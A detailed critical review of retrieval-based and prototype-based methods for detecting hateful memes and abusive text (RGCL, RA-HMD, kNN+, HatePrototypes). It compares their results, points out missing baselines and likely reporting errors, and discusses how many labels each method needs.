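
The paper doesn't report results for keeping the encoder trained on HarMeme and refitting only the logistic-regression head on the HatefulMemes labels, so the 66.6% result can't show whether a vote among retrieved examples uses target labels better than a refitted head does.

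The other is to skip training on HarMeme and classify memes by a vote among examples in the HatefulMemes database, using CLIP's original embeddings. If this scored above 66.6%, training on HarMeme would have made the results worse, and a team facing a new kind of meme would do better to start again from CLIP.

Mei and colleagues also tested only the full set of 8,500 labelled examples. When a new kind of hateful meme appears, a moderation team might have only 20 or 50, too few to train 5 million parameters reliably. Retrieval would be most attractive in that situation, but the results don't show whether a vote beats retraining with so few labels, or how many labels a database needs before it improves on the old classifier.

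## Meme experiments with large multimodal models: the RA-HMD study

RGCL transferred poorly from HarMeme to HatefulMemes, even with 8,500 labelled target memes in its database. Mei and colleagues replaced CLIP with a large multimodal model in RA-HMD, which they presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. On the same test, with the same database, the vote's AUC rose from 66.6% to 77.1%. In the reverse direction, from HatefulMemes to HarMeme, the vote had an AUC of 88.8%, compared with 57.9% for the system's logistic-regression head. But the vote could look up 3,013 labelled HarMeme memes, while the head had not been trained on any of them.

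### Two stages of training

The main model in the study is Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It turns a meme into a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next word. RA-HMD adds a small network that converts the hidden state into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and a logistic-regression head that classifies the embedding.

Stage 1 trains the language model, the small network and the head together on labelled memes. The loss for each meme is the sum of two penalties:

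−log p(correct word) + cross-entropy loss of the head

The correct word is "hateful" or "benign". For a hateful meme, if the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.8 and the head gives a score of 0.6, the loss is 0.22 + 0.51 = 0.73.

This stage uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a correction that is added to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices and has the same shape as the weight matrix. For a weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, thin matrices of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 have only 16,000 trainable numbers in total, instead of a million.

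The word-prediction penalty keeps the model usable as a language model. Mei and colleagues had tried other ways of building embeddings from the model's final layer, one of which reached about 77% accuracy on HatefulMemes but left the model unable to write coherent text. RA-HMD's scores on three general tests of picture understanding stay within 0.1 points of the original model's, while ordinary fine-tuning lowers them by more than a point.

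Stage 2 freezes the language model and trains only the small network and the head, using RGCL's contrastive loss plus the cross-entropy loss. Because the hidden states no longer change, the system can compute them once and save them. Stage 2 then takes about 10 minutes on HatefulMemes, and both stages together take about four hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Three ways to read out an answer

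After training, the same system can classify a meme in three ways:

- The language output compares the probabilities of the words "hateful" and "benign".
- The logistic-regression head scores the 1,024-number embedding.
- The nearest-neighbour vote uses that same embedding to find the 20 most similar memes in a labelled database.

The table gives AUC and then accuracy for Qwen2-VL-7B, both in percent. In the last two columns, the system was trained on the other dataset.

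| Read-out | HatefulMemes, trained on it | HarMeme, trained on it | HatefulMemes, trained on HarMeme | HarMeme, trained on HatefulMemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language output | 90.2 / 81.9 | 92.8 / 88.0 | 74.2 / 64.3 | 64.5 / 60.3 |
| Logistic-regression head | 91.1 / 82.1 | 93.2 / 88.1 | 59.5 / 55.4 | 57.9 / 52.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 90.8 / 81.8 | 93.2 / 88.0 | 77.1 / 69.3 | 88.8 / 81.7 |

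When the training and test memes come from the same dataset, the three read-outs perform almost equally well. All three have learned from the same labels, and voting gives no advantage.

The three read-outs perform differently only when the dataset changes, and Mei and colleagues take this as evidence that the vote generalises much better. But their vote always uses labelled training memes from the dataset it is tested on, while the other two read-outs use no labels from that dataset. The paper does not report a vote among memes from the source dataset, which the RGCL study did include. In that study, the vote beat the head by only 0.6 AUC points when both used the same HarMeme labels.

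The head and the vote use the same 1,024-number embeddings, but on HarMeme the head's AUC is 57.9% and the vote's is 88.8%. The head's low score therefore can't be due to information missing from the embeddings. Its weights were fitted to HatefulMemes, which has different topics and a different definition of what to flag.

On HarMeme, the accuracies of the language output (60.3%) and the head (52.2%) are both below the majority-class accuracy of 65.0%.

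The head does worse than the model did before any training on memes. Prompted directly, the untuned Qwen2-VL-7B has an AUC of 71.9% on HatefulMemes and 64.8% on HarMeme, and its language output stays close to those figures after training on the other dataset. A likely reason for the difference is that the language model learned what "hateful" means from a large amount of general text, while the head learned it from only one collection of memes.

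On HatefulMemes, the language output has an AUC of 74.2% in the final version of the paper, up from 70.2% in the first. The vote, which uses 8,500 labels, now leads by only 2.9 points. With 1,000 test memes, each AUC has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The vote is five points more accurate than the language output, but part of that lead probably comes from where the threshold was set. By the bell-curve approximation used for RGCL, a well-placed threshold would give the language output an accuracy of nearly 68% instead of 64.3%. The vote's 69.3% is already close to the best its AUC allows.

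### Where the gain comes from

We can divide the gain into steps using the paper's appendix, where Mei and colleagues also ran the vote on embeddings from the untuned model and from a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Neither model had the small network that converts the hidden state, so they searched with the hidden state itself. The table again gives AUC and accuracy, and all the fine-tuning used the other dataset.

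| System | Target labels | HatefulMemes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, asked directly | None | 71.9 / 63.2 | 64.8 / 64.1 |
| Vote, untuned model | All | 74.5 / 64.5 | 80.1 / 72.4 |
| Vote, ordinary fine-tuning | All | 75.8 / 67.1 | 84.5 / 75.4 |
| Vote, RA-HMD training | All | 77.1 / 69.3 | 88.8 / 81.7 |

On HarMeme, AUC rises by 24.0 points from the first row to the last. Giving the untuned model a database of target labels adds 15.3 points, ordinary fine-tuning on HatefulMemes adds 4.4, and using RA-HMD's training instead adds another 4.3. The first gain is clearly real, but the other two are less certain individually because, with only 354 test memes, each AUC has a standard error of about two points.

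The same steps add 2.6, 1.3 and 1.3 points on HatefulMemes, where 8,500 labels raise the untuned model's accuracy from 63.2% to 64.5%.

The labels probably help so much more on HarMeme because of two differences between the datasets. First, a general-purpose model can already identify hate to some extent, but without the labels it cannot determine which political jokes HarMeme's annotators counted as harmful. Second, HatefulMemes contains harmless near-copies of hateful memes, so a vote among similar memes can give the wrong label. HarMeme consists of real memes collected with a limited set of search phrases, so a new meme is more likely to closely resemble others with the same label.

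Training on the other dataset improved the vote by 2.6 AUC points on HatefulMemes and 8.7 on HarMeme. This is the paper's best evidence for RA-HMD as a method, since the last three rows have the same labels and voting rule. The RGCL study left open whether voting with the original, untuned embeddings would work better, and for this model it did not.

However, the benefit depends on the training method. The next table shows the vote's AUC when Mei and colleagues left out parts of that training.

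| Training on the other dataset | HatefulMemes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|
| Full RA-HMD | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| Both stages merged into one | 72.2 | 87.5 |
| Stage 1 only | 74.4 | 86.3 |
| Both stages, no contrastive loss | 73.8 | 82.9 |
| Stage 2 only | 72.0 | 84.9 |

A second stage of cross-entropy training on source memes, without the contrastive loss, makes the neighbours less useful in the new domain and gives worse results than stopping after stage 1. Adding the contrastive loss raises the results above those of stage 1.

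Stage 2 on its own trains only the small network and leaves the language model untuned. After this training on HarMeme, the vote's AUC on HatefulMemes is 72.0%, lower than the 74.5% from the untuned model's hidden states with no training. RGCL may have had the same problem, because it also trained a small network on HarMeme on top of a frozen encoder.

### Examples in a prompt, and GPT-4o

Mei and colleagues also compare the vote with in-context examples, labelled memes placed in the model's prompt. With four examples from the target dataset, the model with ordinary fine-tuning has an AUC of 72.3% on HatefulMemes and 67.2% on HarMeme. The RA-HMD model does about as well, with 70.8% and 73.2%. The vote's AUC is 5 to 22 points higher than these results.

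The RA-HMD study concludes that a vote among retrieved memes uses labelled examples more effectively than a prompt does. In its supporting graph, adding examples to the prompt brings no steady improvement, while the vote improves as k, the number of memes counted in the vote, rises to about 20. But even at k = 1, the system has searched thousands of labelled memes to find the most relevant one. The graph therefore compares a few examples with the best matches from a full training set, and it doesn't show how either method would do with, say, 20 labels in total.

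The results show that voting has a practical advantage over this kind of prompt. A vote can draw on thousands of labels, but the models in the study couldn't make good use of even a few more examples in a prompt. The results don't show how voting compares with a classifier trained on the same labels.

The first version of the paper also reports that the system outperforms GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model when the researchers ran it. They used a May 2024 release, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and it also depends on the wording of the question. When asked whether a meme contained "any hateful content or any social abuse", GPT-4o had an accuracy of 66.4% on HatefulMemes and 68.4% on HarMeme. Mei and colleagues chose this general wording because moderators often don't know what kind of abuse a new trend will bring.

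In a second test, the researchers told GPT-4o the type of abuse in each dataset, such as "harmful" for HarMeme. This word or two about the definition raised its accuracy by about five points on each of the two main datasets, to 71.3% and 72.9%. GPT-4o now beat the vote on HatefulMemes, MAMI and PrideMM, without a database of labelled examples. On HarMeme, the vote still led by almost nine points.

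Later systems that need no training on labelled memes are more accurate still. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists one, U-CoT+, which prompts a 14-billion-parameter language model. Its accuracy is 72.5% on HatefulMemes (69.3% for the vote), 79.9% on MAMI (75.6%) and 71.6% on PrideMM (69.3%).

### Four more test sets

Mei and colleagues tested the system trained on HatefulMemes on four further collections:

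- MAMI contains misogynistic and harmless memes from social media, meme sites and anti-women websites.
- Harm-P, the companion to HarMeme, is about US politics.
- MultiOFF contains offensive and inoffensive memes about the 2016 US presidential election.
- PrideMM is about the LGBTQ+ movement, and its labels mark hate.

The table gives accuracy in percent for all six test sets. The encoder used for the vote was trained on HarMeme for the first row and on HatefulMemes for the others. The last two columns show systems with a logistic-regression head, trained on the target dataset's labels.

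| Test set | Target labels | Majority class | Untuned model, asked directly | Vote | RGCL, trained on target | RA-HMD, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatefulMemes | 8,500 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 69.3 | 78.8 | 82.1 |
| HarMeme | 3,013 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 81.7 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
| MAMI | 9,000 | 50.0 | 58.5 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Harm-P | 3,020 | 51.3 | 55.5 | 64.5 | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| MultiOFF | 445 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 67.1 | 71.1 |
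| PrideMM | At most 4,556 | 51.3 | 65.3 | 69.3 | 76.3 | 78.1 |

(For PrideMM, the paper lists 5,063 training memes and 507 test memes. But *MemeTAG* (2026), which presents another meme classifier, gives 5,063 as the size of the whole collection. The paper probably lists the total by mistake, because test memes in the database would have made the task much easier.)

On all six datasets, the vote is more accurate than the untuned model but less accurate than RGCL, an older and far smaller system, when RGCL is trained on the target labels. With a full training set available, retraining RGCL would therefore have been more accurate than storing the same labels for the newer system to look up.

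The vote trails RA-HMD trained on the target by only 4 points on MAMI but by 27 points on Harm-P. Harm-P isn't hard for trained classifiers, since even a plain fine-tuned CLIP model reaches 80.6% accuracy. The vote reached only 64.5%, even with about 3,000 labels from the same collection. One possible reason is that harmful and harmless memes in Harm-P often show the same politicians, so a meme's nearest neighbours share its subject rather than its label.

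On MAMI, the vote beats the untuned model by 17 points of accuracy but only 5 points of AUC (81.4% to 76.2%). Much of the accuracy lead therefore probably comes from the untuned model's badly placed threshold. The bell-curve approximation suggests that the model could reach about 69% accuracy with a better threshold. Finding it would take some labelled memes, though far fewer than 9,000.

Of the six datasets, MultiOFF is closest to the case where retrieval seems most attractive, a new topic with few labels. The vote classifies 95 of the 149 test memes correctly (63.8%), while always choosing the more common answer would get 91 right. The untuned model gets 63.4% with no labels, so the 445 labels add almost nothing to accuracy.

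Accuracy slightly understates how well the vote does here. The paper lists 91 offensive test memes and 58 inoffensive ones, but these numbers must be the wrong way round. In the first version, GPT-4o has an accuracy of 63.1% and an F1 of 15.4% on MultiOFF, which is possible with 58 offensive memes but not with 91. With the corrected numbers, the vote's F1 of 55.6% means it finds about 34 of the 58 offensive memes, where a program that always answered "not offensive" would find none, and wrongly flags about 30 of the 91 others.

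Other systems have since done better on MultiOFF without labels. *SyRHM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 64.4% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B when prompted directly, and 69.8% for its own system, which retrieves similar memes for context but does not use their labels.

### The missing refitted head

Mei and colleagues don't report results on any of the six datasets for a logistic-regression head refitted on the target embeddings and labels available to the vote. The RGCL study also lacks this comparison.

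The result is hard to predict. Harmful memes from a new domain may form several small, scattered groups, which would favour the vote because its boundary can curve around them. But a refitted head can ignore the parts of the embedding that only encode topic.

The nearest substitute is one of the paper's tests of individual stages, in which the language model stays untuned and stage 2 trains the small network and the head on the target dataset's own labels. The table compares this system's AUC and accuracy with those of the two relevant votes. All three systems have the same target labels.

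| System | HatefulMemes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, vote | 74.5 / 64.5 | 80.1 / 72.4 |
| Trained on the other dataset, vote | 77.1 / 69.3 | 88.8 / 81.7 |
| Untuned model, small network and head trained on target labels | 84.4 / 74.2 | 90.1 / 85.6 |

The first and third rows use the same frozen language model and the same labels. On both datasets, training the small network and head on those labels gives an AUC about 10 points higher than using them in a vote. The trained head also has a higher AUC than the full RA-HMD vote, by 7.3 points on HatefulMemes and 1.3 on HarMeme, although the RA-HMD encoder also benefits from thousands of labelled memes from the other dataset. The AUC difference on HarMeme is smaller than its likely sampling error, but the trained head's accuracy there is almost four points higher.

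This shows that a team with thousands of target labels can leave the large model untouched, train the small network for a few minutes, and do at least as well as the vote. It is still not the missing test, because the small network has about 5 million trainable parameters, compared with 1,025 for a plain logistic regression on RA-HMD's embeddings, and its training includes the contrastive loss. With only a few dozen labels, a network of that size might overfit, and the vote might do better.

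Another team could run the missing test with fairly little effort, because the page *Qwen2 VL 7B Harm C LMM RGCL* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has fine-tuned weights from the project.

### Mismatched figures and the lack of a replication

The RA-HMD paper also gives results for RGCL that differ from those in the original study. For training on HarMeme and testing on HatefulMemes, it lists an AUC of 69.9% and an accuracy of 66.9%. The best result Mei and colleagues originally reported was 66.6% and 59.9%, for a vote with HatefulMemes labels. The RA-HMD paper doesn't state which read-out it used.

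This matters most for the comparison on HarMeme, where the later paper lists an AUC of 64.3% for RGCL and 88.8% for RA-HMD. If RGCL used a vote with target labels, the large multimodal model's embeddings are far better for this purpose than RGCL's. If RGCL used its classifier head, much of the difference probably comes from the labels again.

There is little independent evidence for RA-HMD's results. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu and colleagues report that RA-HMD on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches accuracies of 80.8% on HatefulMemes, 81.0% on MAMI and 78.0% on PrideMM, all within about a point of the original results. But they may have taken these figures from *ExPO-HM*, where Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already run RA-HMD on that model, and that paper has the same lead researcher as RA-HMD. Both papers also test RA-HMD on the dataset it was trained on, where the choice of read-out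 hardly matters. No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the cross-dataset vote, so the 88.8% on HarMeme comes from one team's experiments.

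## Text experiments: learned votes and class prototypes

In the meme studies, the best vote had access to thousands of target labels, while the heads it beat had none. Two text studies divide the labels differently. In one, a plain vote without target labels does much worse than the methods that have them. In the other, a method that has target labels and compares each post with two class averages usually beats the old head.

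### An English database for other languages

In *A Neighbourhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging*, Sarwar, Zlatkova and colleagues (2021) wanted to detect abusive comments in languages with few labelled examples. Their retrieval database holds 159,571 English comments from Wikipedia. Annotators had marked 10.2% of them as toxic, obscene, threatening or insulting, and the researchers merged all such labels into one, "flagged".

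The target comments are in Spanish, Italian and Turkish. They also come from Wikipedia, so the platform stays the same. Each language has 1,500 to 1,800 labelled comments for training and 500 or 600 for testing. Sarwar and colleagues kept the target comments out of the database because there were so few of them.

Searching an English database with a Turkish comment requires an encoder whose embeddings don't depend on the language of the text. The experiments used LaBSE, a Google sentence encoder trained on 6 billion pairs of sentences in different languages. It gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, but it was not trained to separate abusive comments from harmless ones.

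In a Turkish example from the paper, a flagged comment tells someone, with an expletive, to get lost because the writer will do as they please. The ten English comments that LaBSE places nearest to it all express roughly the same idea. Four contain an insult and are labelled "flagged", with similarities of 0.88, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.77. The other six are harmless remarks such as "i shall go ahead and do it", with similarities from 0.83 down to 0.68. The vote is 6 to 4 for "neutral", which is wrong. Weighting the votes by similarity still gives "neutral", by 4.41 to 3.30.

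The neighbours still contain a useful signal. Ten random English comments would include about one flagged comment, so four flagged neighbours strongly suggest abuse. Counting each flagged vote about nine times, to correct for the base rate, would give the right answer. So would using only the five nearest comments, four of which are flagged. Sarwar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 neighbours and found that 10 worked best overall, but they don't report trying a lower threshold or a correction for the base rate.

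### How kNN+ replaces counting

Their own system, kNN+, uses the same ten neighbours but learns how to combine them. It relies on a second encoder, XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, and works in four steps:

1. LaBSE finds the ten most similar English comments.
2. XLM-R turns each pair, made up of the new comment and one neighbour, into a list of numbers that describes how the two relate.
3. A small network gives the ten pairs weights that add up to 1 and computes the weighted average of their lists.
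4. A final layer turns that average into "flagged" or "neutral".

Step 2 has two versions. The cross-encoder joins the two comments into one text and runs XLM-R on it, so words in one comment can affect how the model represents words in the other. The bi-encoder runs XLM-R on each comment separately, giving embeddings q and c, and joins q, c and |q − c| into one vector. The bi-encoder is faster because the system can compute and store the neighbours' embeddings in advance.

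Training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

loss = w · (label-agreement loss) + (1 − w) · (classification loss)

The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy for the new comment's label. The label-agreement loss is a cross-entropy for whether the comment and a given neighbour have the same label. For the Turkish comment, the correct answer is yes for four neighbours and no for six. Each training comment gives the model ten extra yes-or-no questions to train on, which is useful when labels are scarce. A weight w of about 0.7 worked well, and higher values made the results worse.

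Training on pairs has a similar effect to RGCL's contrastive loss. In the trained bi-encoder's embeddings, the four flagged neighbours have similarities of 0.99 or 1.0 to the Turkish comment, while the six neutral ones are between −0.16 and −0.20. Sarwar and colleagues used these similarities to reorder LaBSE's ten neighbours, then took an ordinary majority vote among the top few. The new order gave a better F1 than LaBSE's own for every number of neighbours they tested.

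kNN+ is trained on labelled comments in the target language, which is Spanish, Italian or Turkish. Setting it up for a new language therefore means training a large encoder on labelled comments in that language, and only later additions to the database avoid retraining. Sarwar and colleagues present such additions as an advantage, but they didn't run an experiment in which the database changed after training.

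Unlike a plain vote, a trained kNN+ uses the text of the neighbours but not their labels. A new database entry therefore has the same effect whether a moderator stores it as "flagged" or "neutral", and correcting a wrong label changes nothing. If a platform widened its definition of abuse, moderators would have to retrain kNN+, because adding examples would not teach it the new rule.

### Where the improvement comes from

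The table gives F1 in percent, apparently for the flagged class. Since 15% of the target comments are flagged, a program that flagged everything would score about 26. The kNN+ results are for the cross-encoder.

| System | Labels used for training | Spanish | Italian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE, majority vote | None | 44.7 | 48.5 | 66.0 |
| LaBSE, vote weighted by similarity | None | 44.8 | 38.3 | 52.1 |
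| Logistic regression on averaged word embeddings | Target | 55.3 | 47.2 | 64.2 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | Target | 63.5 | 56.4 | 80.6 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | English and target mixed | 64.2 | 58.5 | 76.1 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | English, then target | 60.5 | 58.3 | 81.2 |
| kNN+ with the same XLM-R | Target | 58.9 | 63.8 | 78.5 |
| kNN+ with paraphrase-trained XLM-R | Target | 59.4 | 67.0 | 84.4 |
| kNN+ with paraphrase-trained XLM-R | English, then target | 61.2 | 61.1 | 85.0 |

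The majority vote scores 8 to 19 points below XLM-R fine-tuned on the target language. This comparison favors XLM-R, which has target-language labels while the vote has only English ones, whereas the comparisons in the meme studies favored retrieval. A fair comparison would use XLM-R fine-tuned only on the English comments, but the table doesn't include that result.

The method in the third row is close to a refitted head, since it fits a logistic regression to fixed embeddings using only target labels. Each embedding is a crude average of the comment's word embeddings. With 1,500 to 1,800 target labels, the head still beats the vote by 11 points in Spanish and is within 2 points of it in Italian and Turkish, although the vote uses about 160,000 English labels. A logistic regression on the LaBSE embeddings would have been more informative, because it would have used the same encoder as the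 vote.

Weighting the vote by similarity lowers its score by 10 points in Italian and 14 in Turkish. This is odd because, when ten neighbours have fairly similar weights, the weighted and unweighted votes should disagree only if the vote is tied or nearly tied. The handling of 5–5 ties might explain the difference.

kNN+ appears to do better than all its rivals in Italian and Turkish, though not in Spanish. Sarwar and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.6 points over the three languages. This matches the difference between kNN+ with the paraphrase-trained encoder, which averages 70.3, and XLM-R fine-tuned on English and then the target language, which averages 66.7.

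However, those two systems use different encoders. The paraphrase-trained XLM-R had extra training on translations in 50 languages and on the output of an English model trained on 50 million paraphrases. None of the competing fine-tuned systems had this extra training. With the ordinary XLM-R, kNN+ averages 67.1, compared with 66.8 for simply fine-tuning the same model on the same target labels. Nearly all of the average gain therefore appears only after the change of encoder, and fine-tuning the better encoder in the ordinary way might have given much of it.

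The test sets are also small. A set of 500 comments has about 75 that are flagged, so a single F1 score could easily be off by several points.

In a separate experiment, Sarwar and colleagues trained one model on all three languages together, with 5,000 target comments. The better, paraphrase-trained encoder did not help by itself. The bi-encoder scored 63.7 with it and 65.5 with the ordinary XLM-R. When also trained on the English comments, the paraphrase-trained version scored 67.6, compared with 64.4 for XLM-R fine-tuned on English and then the target languages. This lead is similar in size to the one in the main experiment, but the bi-encoder again had the better encoder.

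The experiments lack a control that runs kNN+ with random neighbours. The cross-encoder processes the full text of the new comment ten times, so it could learn to classify the comment itself and largely ignore the retrieved neighbours. If random English comments worked as well as similar ones, the gain would come from the extra training questions, not from retrieval.

### Votes on fine-tuned encoders

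Sarwar and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary vote works better on a fine-tuned encoder. They used the embeddings from each of the three fine-tuned XLM-R models to find neighbours among the English comments, then counted those neighbours' labels. The table gives F1 for each model's own classification head and for this vote, in the order Spanish, Italian, Turkish.

| XLM-R fine-tuned on | Own head | Vote among English comments |
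|---|---|---|
| Target | 63.5 / 56.4 / 80.6 | 32.3 / 23.8 / 48.5 |
| English and target mixed | 64.2 / 58.5 / 76.1 | 40.9 / 30.3 / 38.2 |
| English, then target | 60.5 / 58.3 / 81.2 | 29.7 / 34.9 / 32.2 |

The vote scores 23 to 49 points lower than the head on the same encoder, and it does worse than the LaBSE majority vote in every case. This is not too surprising for the first model, since its fine-tuning included no English comments and may not have arranged them usefully.

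The result for the mixed model is harder to explain. It was trained to separate flagged from neutral comments in both languages, so a flagged Italian comment should have mostly flagged English neighbours. In RA-HMD, the head and the vote had nearly identical results once training had covered both the database and the test domain. Perhaps the mixed model keeps English and Italian comments in separate regions, so that the nearest English comments are weak evidence of the label. The lack of correction for the 10% base rate could also contribute.

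Whatever the reason, these encoders work well with a classification head but not with a vote. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the label-agreement loss and RGCL's contrastive loss train the distances between embeddings to reflect the labels.

### A smaller test with translated comments

The plain vote looks much better on WUL, a set of 600 Wikipedia comments in six languages. Translators produced the German, Russian, Turkish, Albanian and Hungarian versions from the English originals. (The paper labels Hungarian as HR, the code for Croatian, so "Hungarian" is probably a mistake.) Half the comments are flagged, and each language has 400 comments for training and 100 for testing.

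The LaBSE majority vote scores between 70.8 and 84.1, with an average of 78.3. XLM-R fine-tuned on the 400 target comments averages 77.3 and scores lower than the vote in four of the six languages. So a vote that uses no target labels can match a large model trained on a few hundred, at least when a large database covers the same kind of content.

There are two reasons for caution. On a balanced test set, a program that flags everything already has an F1 of 67, which accounts for much of the difference from the Spanish, Italian and Turkish results. The second reason is more serious. The English originals and the database both come from Wikipedia comments, and the paper doesn't mention a check for overlap. If some of the originals are in the database, LaBSE would be very good at finding them, because it was trained to match translations. The vote would then copy the right label from the same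 comment in English.

XLM-R does better than the vote when it is fine-tuned on a mixture of labelled English and target comments, averaging 86.5. The best version of kNN+, again with the paraphrase-trained encoder, averages 89.0. This 2.5-point difference could be chance, since each language has only 100 test comments and the underlying comments are the same in all six.

### Class averages from the target dataset

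HatePrototypes, the method in which a post gets the class of the nearer average embedding, comes closer to the situation in the RA-HMD study. Proskurina and colleagues released it in November 2025 and presented it at LREC, a conference on language resources, in May 2026. They fine-tuned BERT and OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on four datasets:

- HateXplain and OLID consist mostly of explicit hate or offensive language.
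- The Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) contains hostility expressed indirectly, for example through sarcasm or coded terms.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains statements that imply a stereotype about a group.

For the main test, they took a model fine-tuned on one dataset and kept its weights fixed. They then built a hateful and a benign prototype from 500 training examples per class in a different dataset, and used them to classify that dataset's test posts. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for BERT, averaged over ten training runs. Each cell lists the score for the model's original head first and the score for the prototypes second.

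| Fine-tuned on | Tested on HateXplain | Tested on OLID | Tested on IHC | Tested on SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 78.0 / 77.1 | 47.0 / 67.4 | 58.2 / 61.5 | 43.4 / 71.4 |
| OLID | 58.0 / 61.4 | 79.8 / 79.9 | 56.3 / 57.2 | 65.6 / 65.2 |
| IHC | 58.8 / 62.5 | 51.0 / 60.8 | 73.5 / 73.8 | 64.6 / 68.6 |
| SBIC | 50.6 / 67.3 | 69.5 / 72.8 | 54.1 / 60.7 | 82.2 / 82.4 |

When a model is tested on the dataset it was fine-tuned on, class prototypes and the classification head perform equally well. When it is tested on a different dataset, prototypes do better than the original head in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception is the model fine-tuned on OLID and tested on SBIC, where prototypes do slightly worse. The average gain is 8.3 points for BERT and 10.4 for OPT. The largest gain is 28.0 points, for a model fine-tuned on HateXplain and tested on SBIC, but half the gains are below 4 points.

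These prototypes are built using 1,000 target labels and the old head used none, so the comparison has the same flaw as the main comparison in the RA-HMD study. Since a pair of prototypes is effectively a quickly refitted head, the gains are better evidence for refitting than for looking up individual neighbours.

Part of the gain probably comes from moving the threshold. The HateXplain model's head is only 44% accurate on SBIC, where labelling every post hateful would be 68% accurate. Its accuracy and macro-F1 imply that it caught about a quarter of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the benign ones. Under the bell-curve approximation used for the meme studies, a better threshold could have raised its macro-F1 from 43 to about 59, which is more than half of the 28-point gain. This estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over ten runs.

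On average, the BERT models score 56.4 on other datasets with their own heads and 64.7 with prototypes, compared with 78.4 for a model fine-tuned on the target dataset. Prototypes therefore recover a little over a third of the difference. On IHC, the hardest target, all three transferred BERT models have an accuracy between 59% and 64%, while always answering "benign" would give 65%.

Proskurina and colleagues examined which kinds of implicit hate the IHC prototypes miss. Models fine-tuned on other datasets did worst on incitement, catching only 40% to 58% of the posts. Many of the missed posts contain calls to action worded as appeals to group loyalty or in otherwise positive language. The hateful prototype is a single average, and one point in the embedding space may not be enough to represent these posts along with ironic jokes and crude stereotypes. A vote could treat each kind separately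 and would be worth testing here, but the study did not include one.

### How many labels the averages need

Prototypes built from 50 examples per class did almost as well as those built from 500. The researchers tested this on four pairs of datasets, drawing 100 random samples of each size. For two of the pairs, F1 rose from about 55 with the smallest samples to between 70 and 75, levelling off between 50 and 200 examples per class.

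Averages need few labels because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With 50 examples, it is already down by a factor of seven. After that, the main limit is how well the encoder separates the classes, which more examples can't improve.

A moderation team could realistically collect a hundred labels in total when a new kind of hate appears. The meme studies tested only full training sets, so this experiment is more useful evidence about small numbers of labels. However, Proskurina and colleagues did not compare their method with another that used the same labels, such as a logistic regression fitted to the same 100 or 1,000 embeddings or a model fine-tuned on those posts.

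### Prototypes for safety models

The method also works with models not fine-tuned on any of the four datasets. Proskurina and colleagues tested it on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, a Meta model that checks text for many kinds of unsafe content, and on BLOOMZ-Guardrail, which has 3 billion parameters. For each model, they compared its normal output with prototypes built from its embeddings of target posts. The table gives macro-F1.

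| Test set | Llama Guard, normal output | Llama Guard, prototypes | BLOOMZ-Guardrail, normal output | BLOOMZ-Guardrail, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 64.0 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| OLID | 46.4 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| IHC | 52.7 | 62.3 | 49.5 | 60.9 |
| SBIC | 52.1 | 70.3 | 44.2 | 54.5 |

Prototypes raised macro-F1 in all eight cases, by 2 to 18 points, though accuracy fell slightly for BLOOMZ-Guardrail on OLID and IHC. Llama Guard's normal output is a weak comparison because the researchers counted any "unsafe" answer as hateful, including answers about topics other than hate. The prototypes replace this broad definition with the target dataset's own.

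Llama Guard's prototypes average 65.3 over the four test sets, about the same as the 64.7 for BERT models fine-tuned on a different hate-speech dataset. A general safety model can therefore be as good a starting point as a smaller encoder trained on a different kind of hate speech.

### Prototypes borrowed from another dataset

Proskurina and colleagues also fine-tuned and tested a model on one dataset but built the prototypes from another. They report the share of performance kept, which is the macro-F1 with borrowed prototypes divided by the macro-F1 with the dataset's own prototypes.

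The models fine-tuned on OLID kept 95% to 100%. Among the other models, BERT usually kept more than OPT. On one pairing of IHC and SBIC, BERT kept 96.7% and OPT kept 64.0%. On a pairing of HateXplain and OLID, BERT kept 90.1% and OPT kept 72.4%.

The encoder in this test had been fine-tuned on the target dataset's full training set, which has between about 9,000 and 35,000 labelled posts. A team without target data could not build such a system, although the paper presents the test as relevant to situations in which training data from the target domain may be unavailable.

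The result mostly reflects how strongly fine-tuning separates the classes. Suppose fine-tuning places hateful target posts near +1 on some axis and benign ones near −1. Hateful posts from another dataset might average only +0.3, and benign ones −0.3, because the model is often wrong about them. The difference between these two prototypes still points in the right direction, so a target post near +1 is still closer to the hateful one. Posts from another dataset can therefore represent the target domain poorly and still give nearly the right boundary, as long as the encoder already separates the classes in that domain.

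### Why the vote failed and the averages succeeded

The kNN+ study's test of the plain vote and the HatePrototypes study's test of prototypes differ in almost every important respect, so their seemingly opposite results on whether stored examples help are hard to compare.

| | Plain vote in the kNN+ study | Prototypes in the main HatePrototypes test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | English source comments | Target posts |
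| Share of stored examples that are hateful or flagged | 10% | 50% |
| Encoder | LaBSE, trained to match meanings, or fine-tuned XLM-R | BERT or OPT, fine-tuned on another hate-speech dataset |
| Main rival | Models trained on target labels | A head with no target labels |

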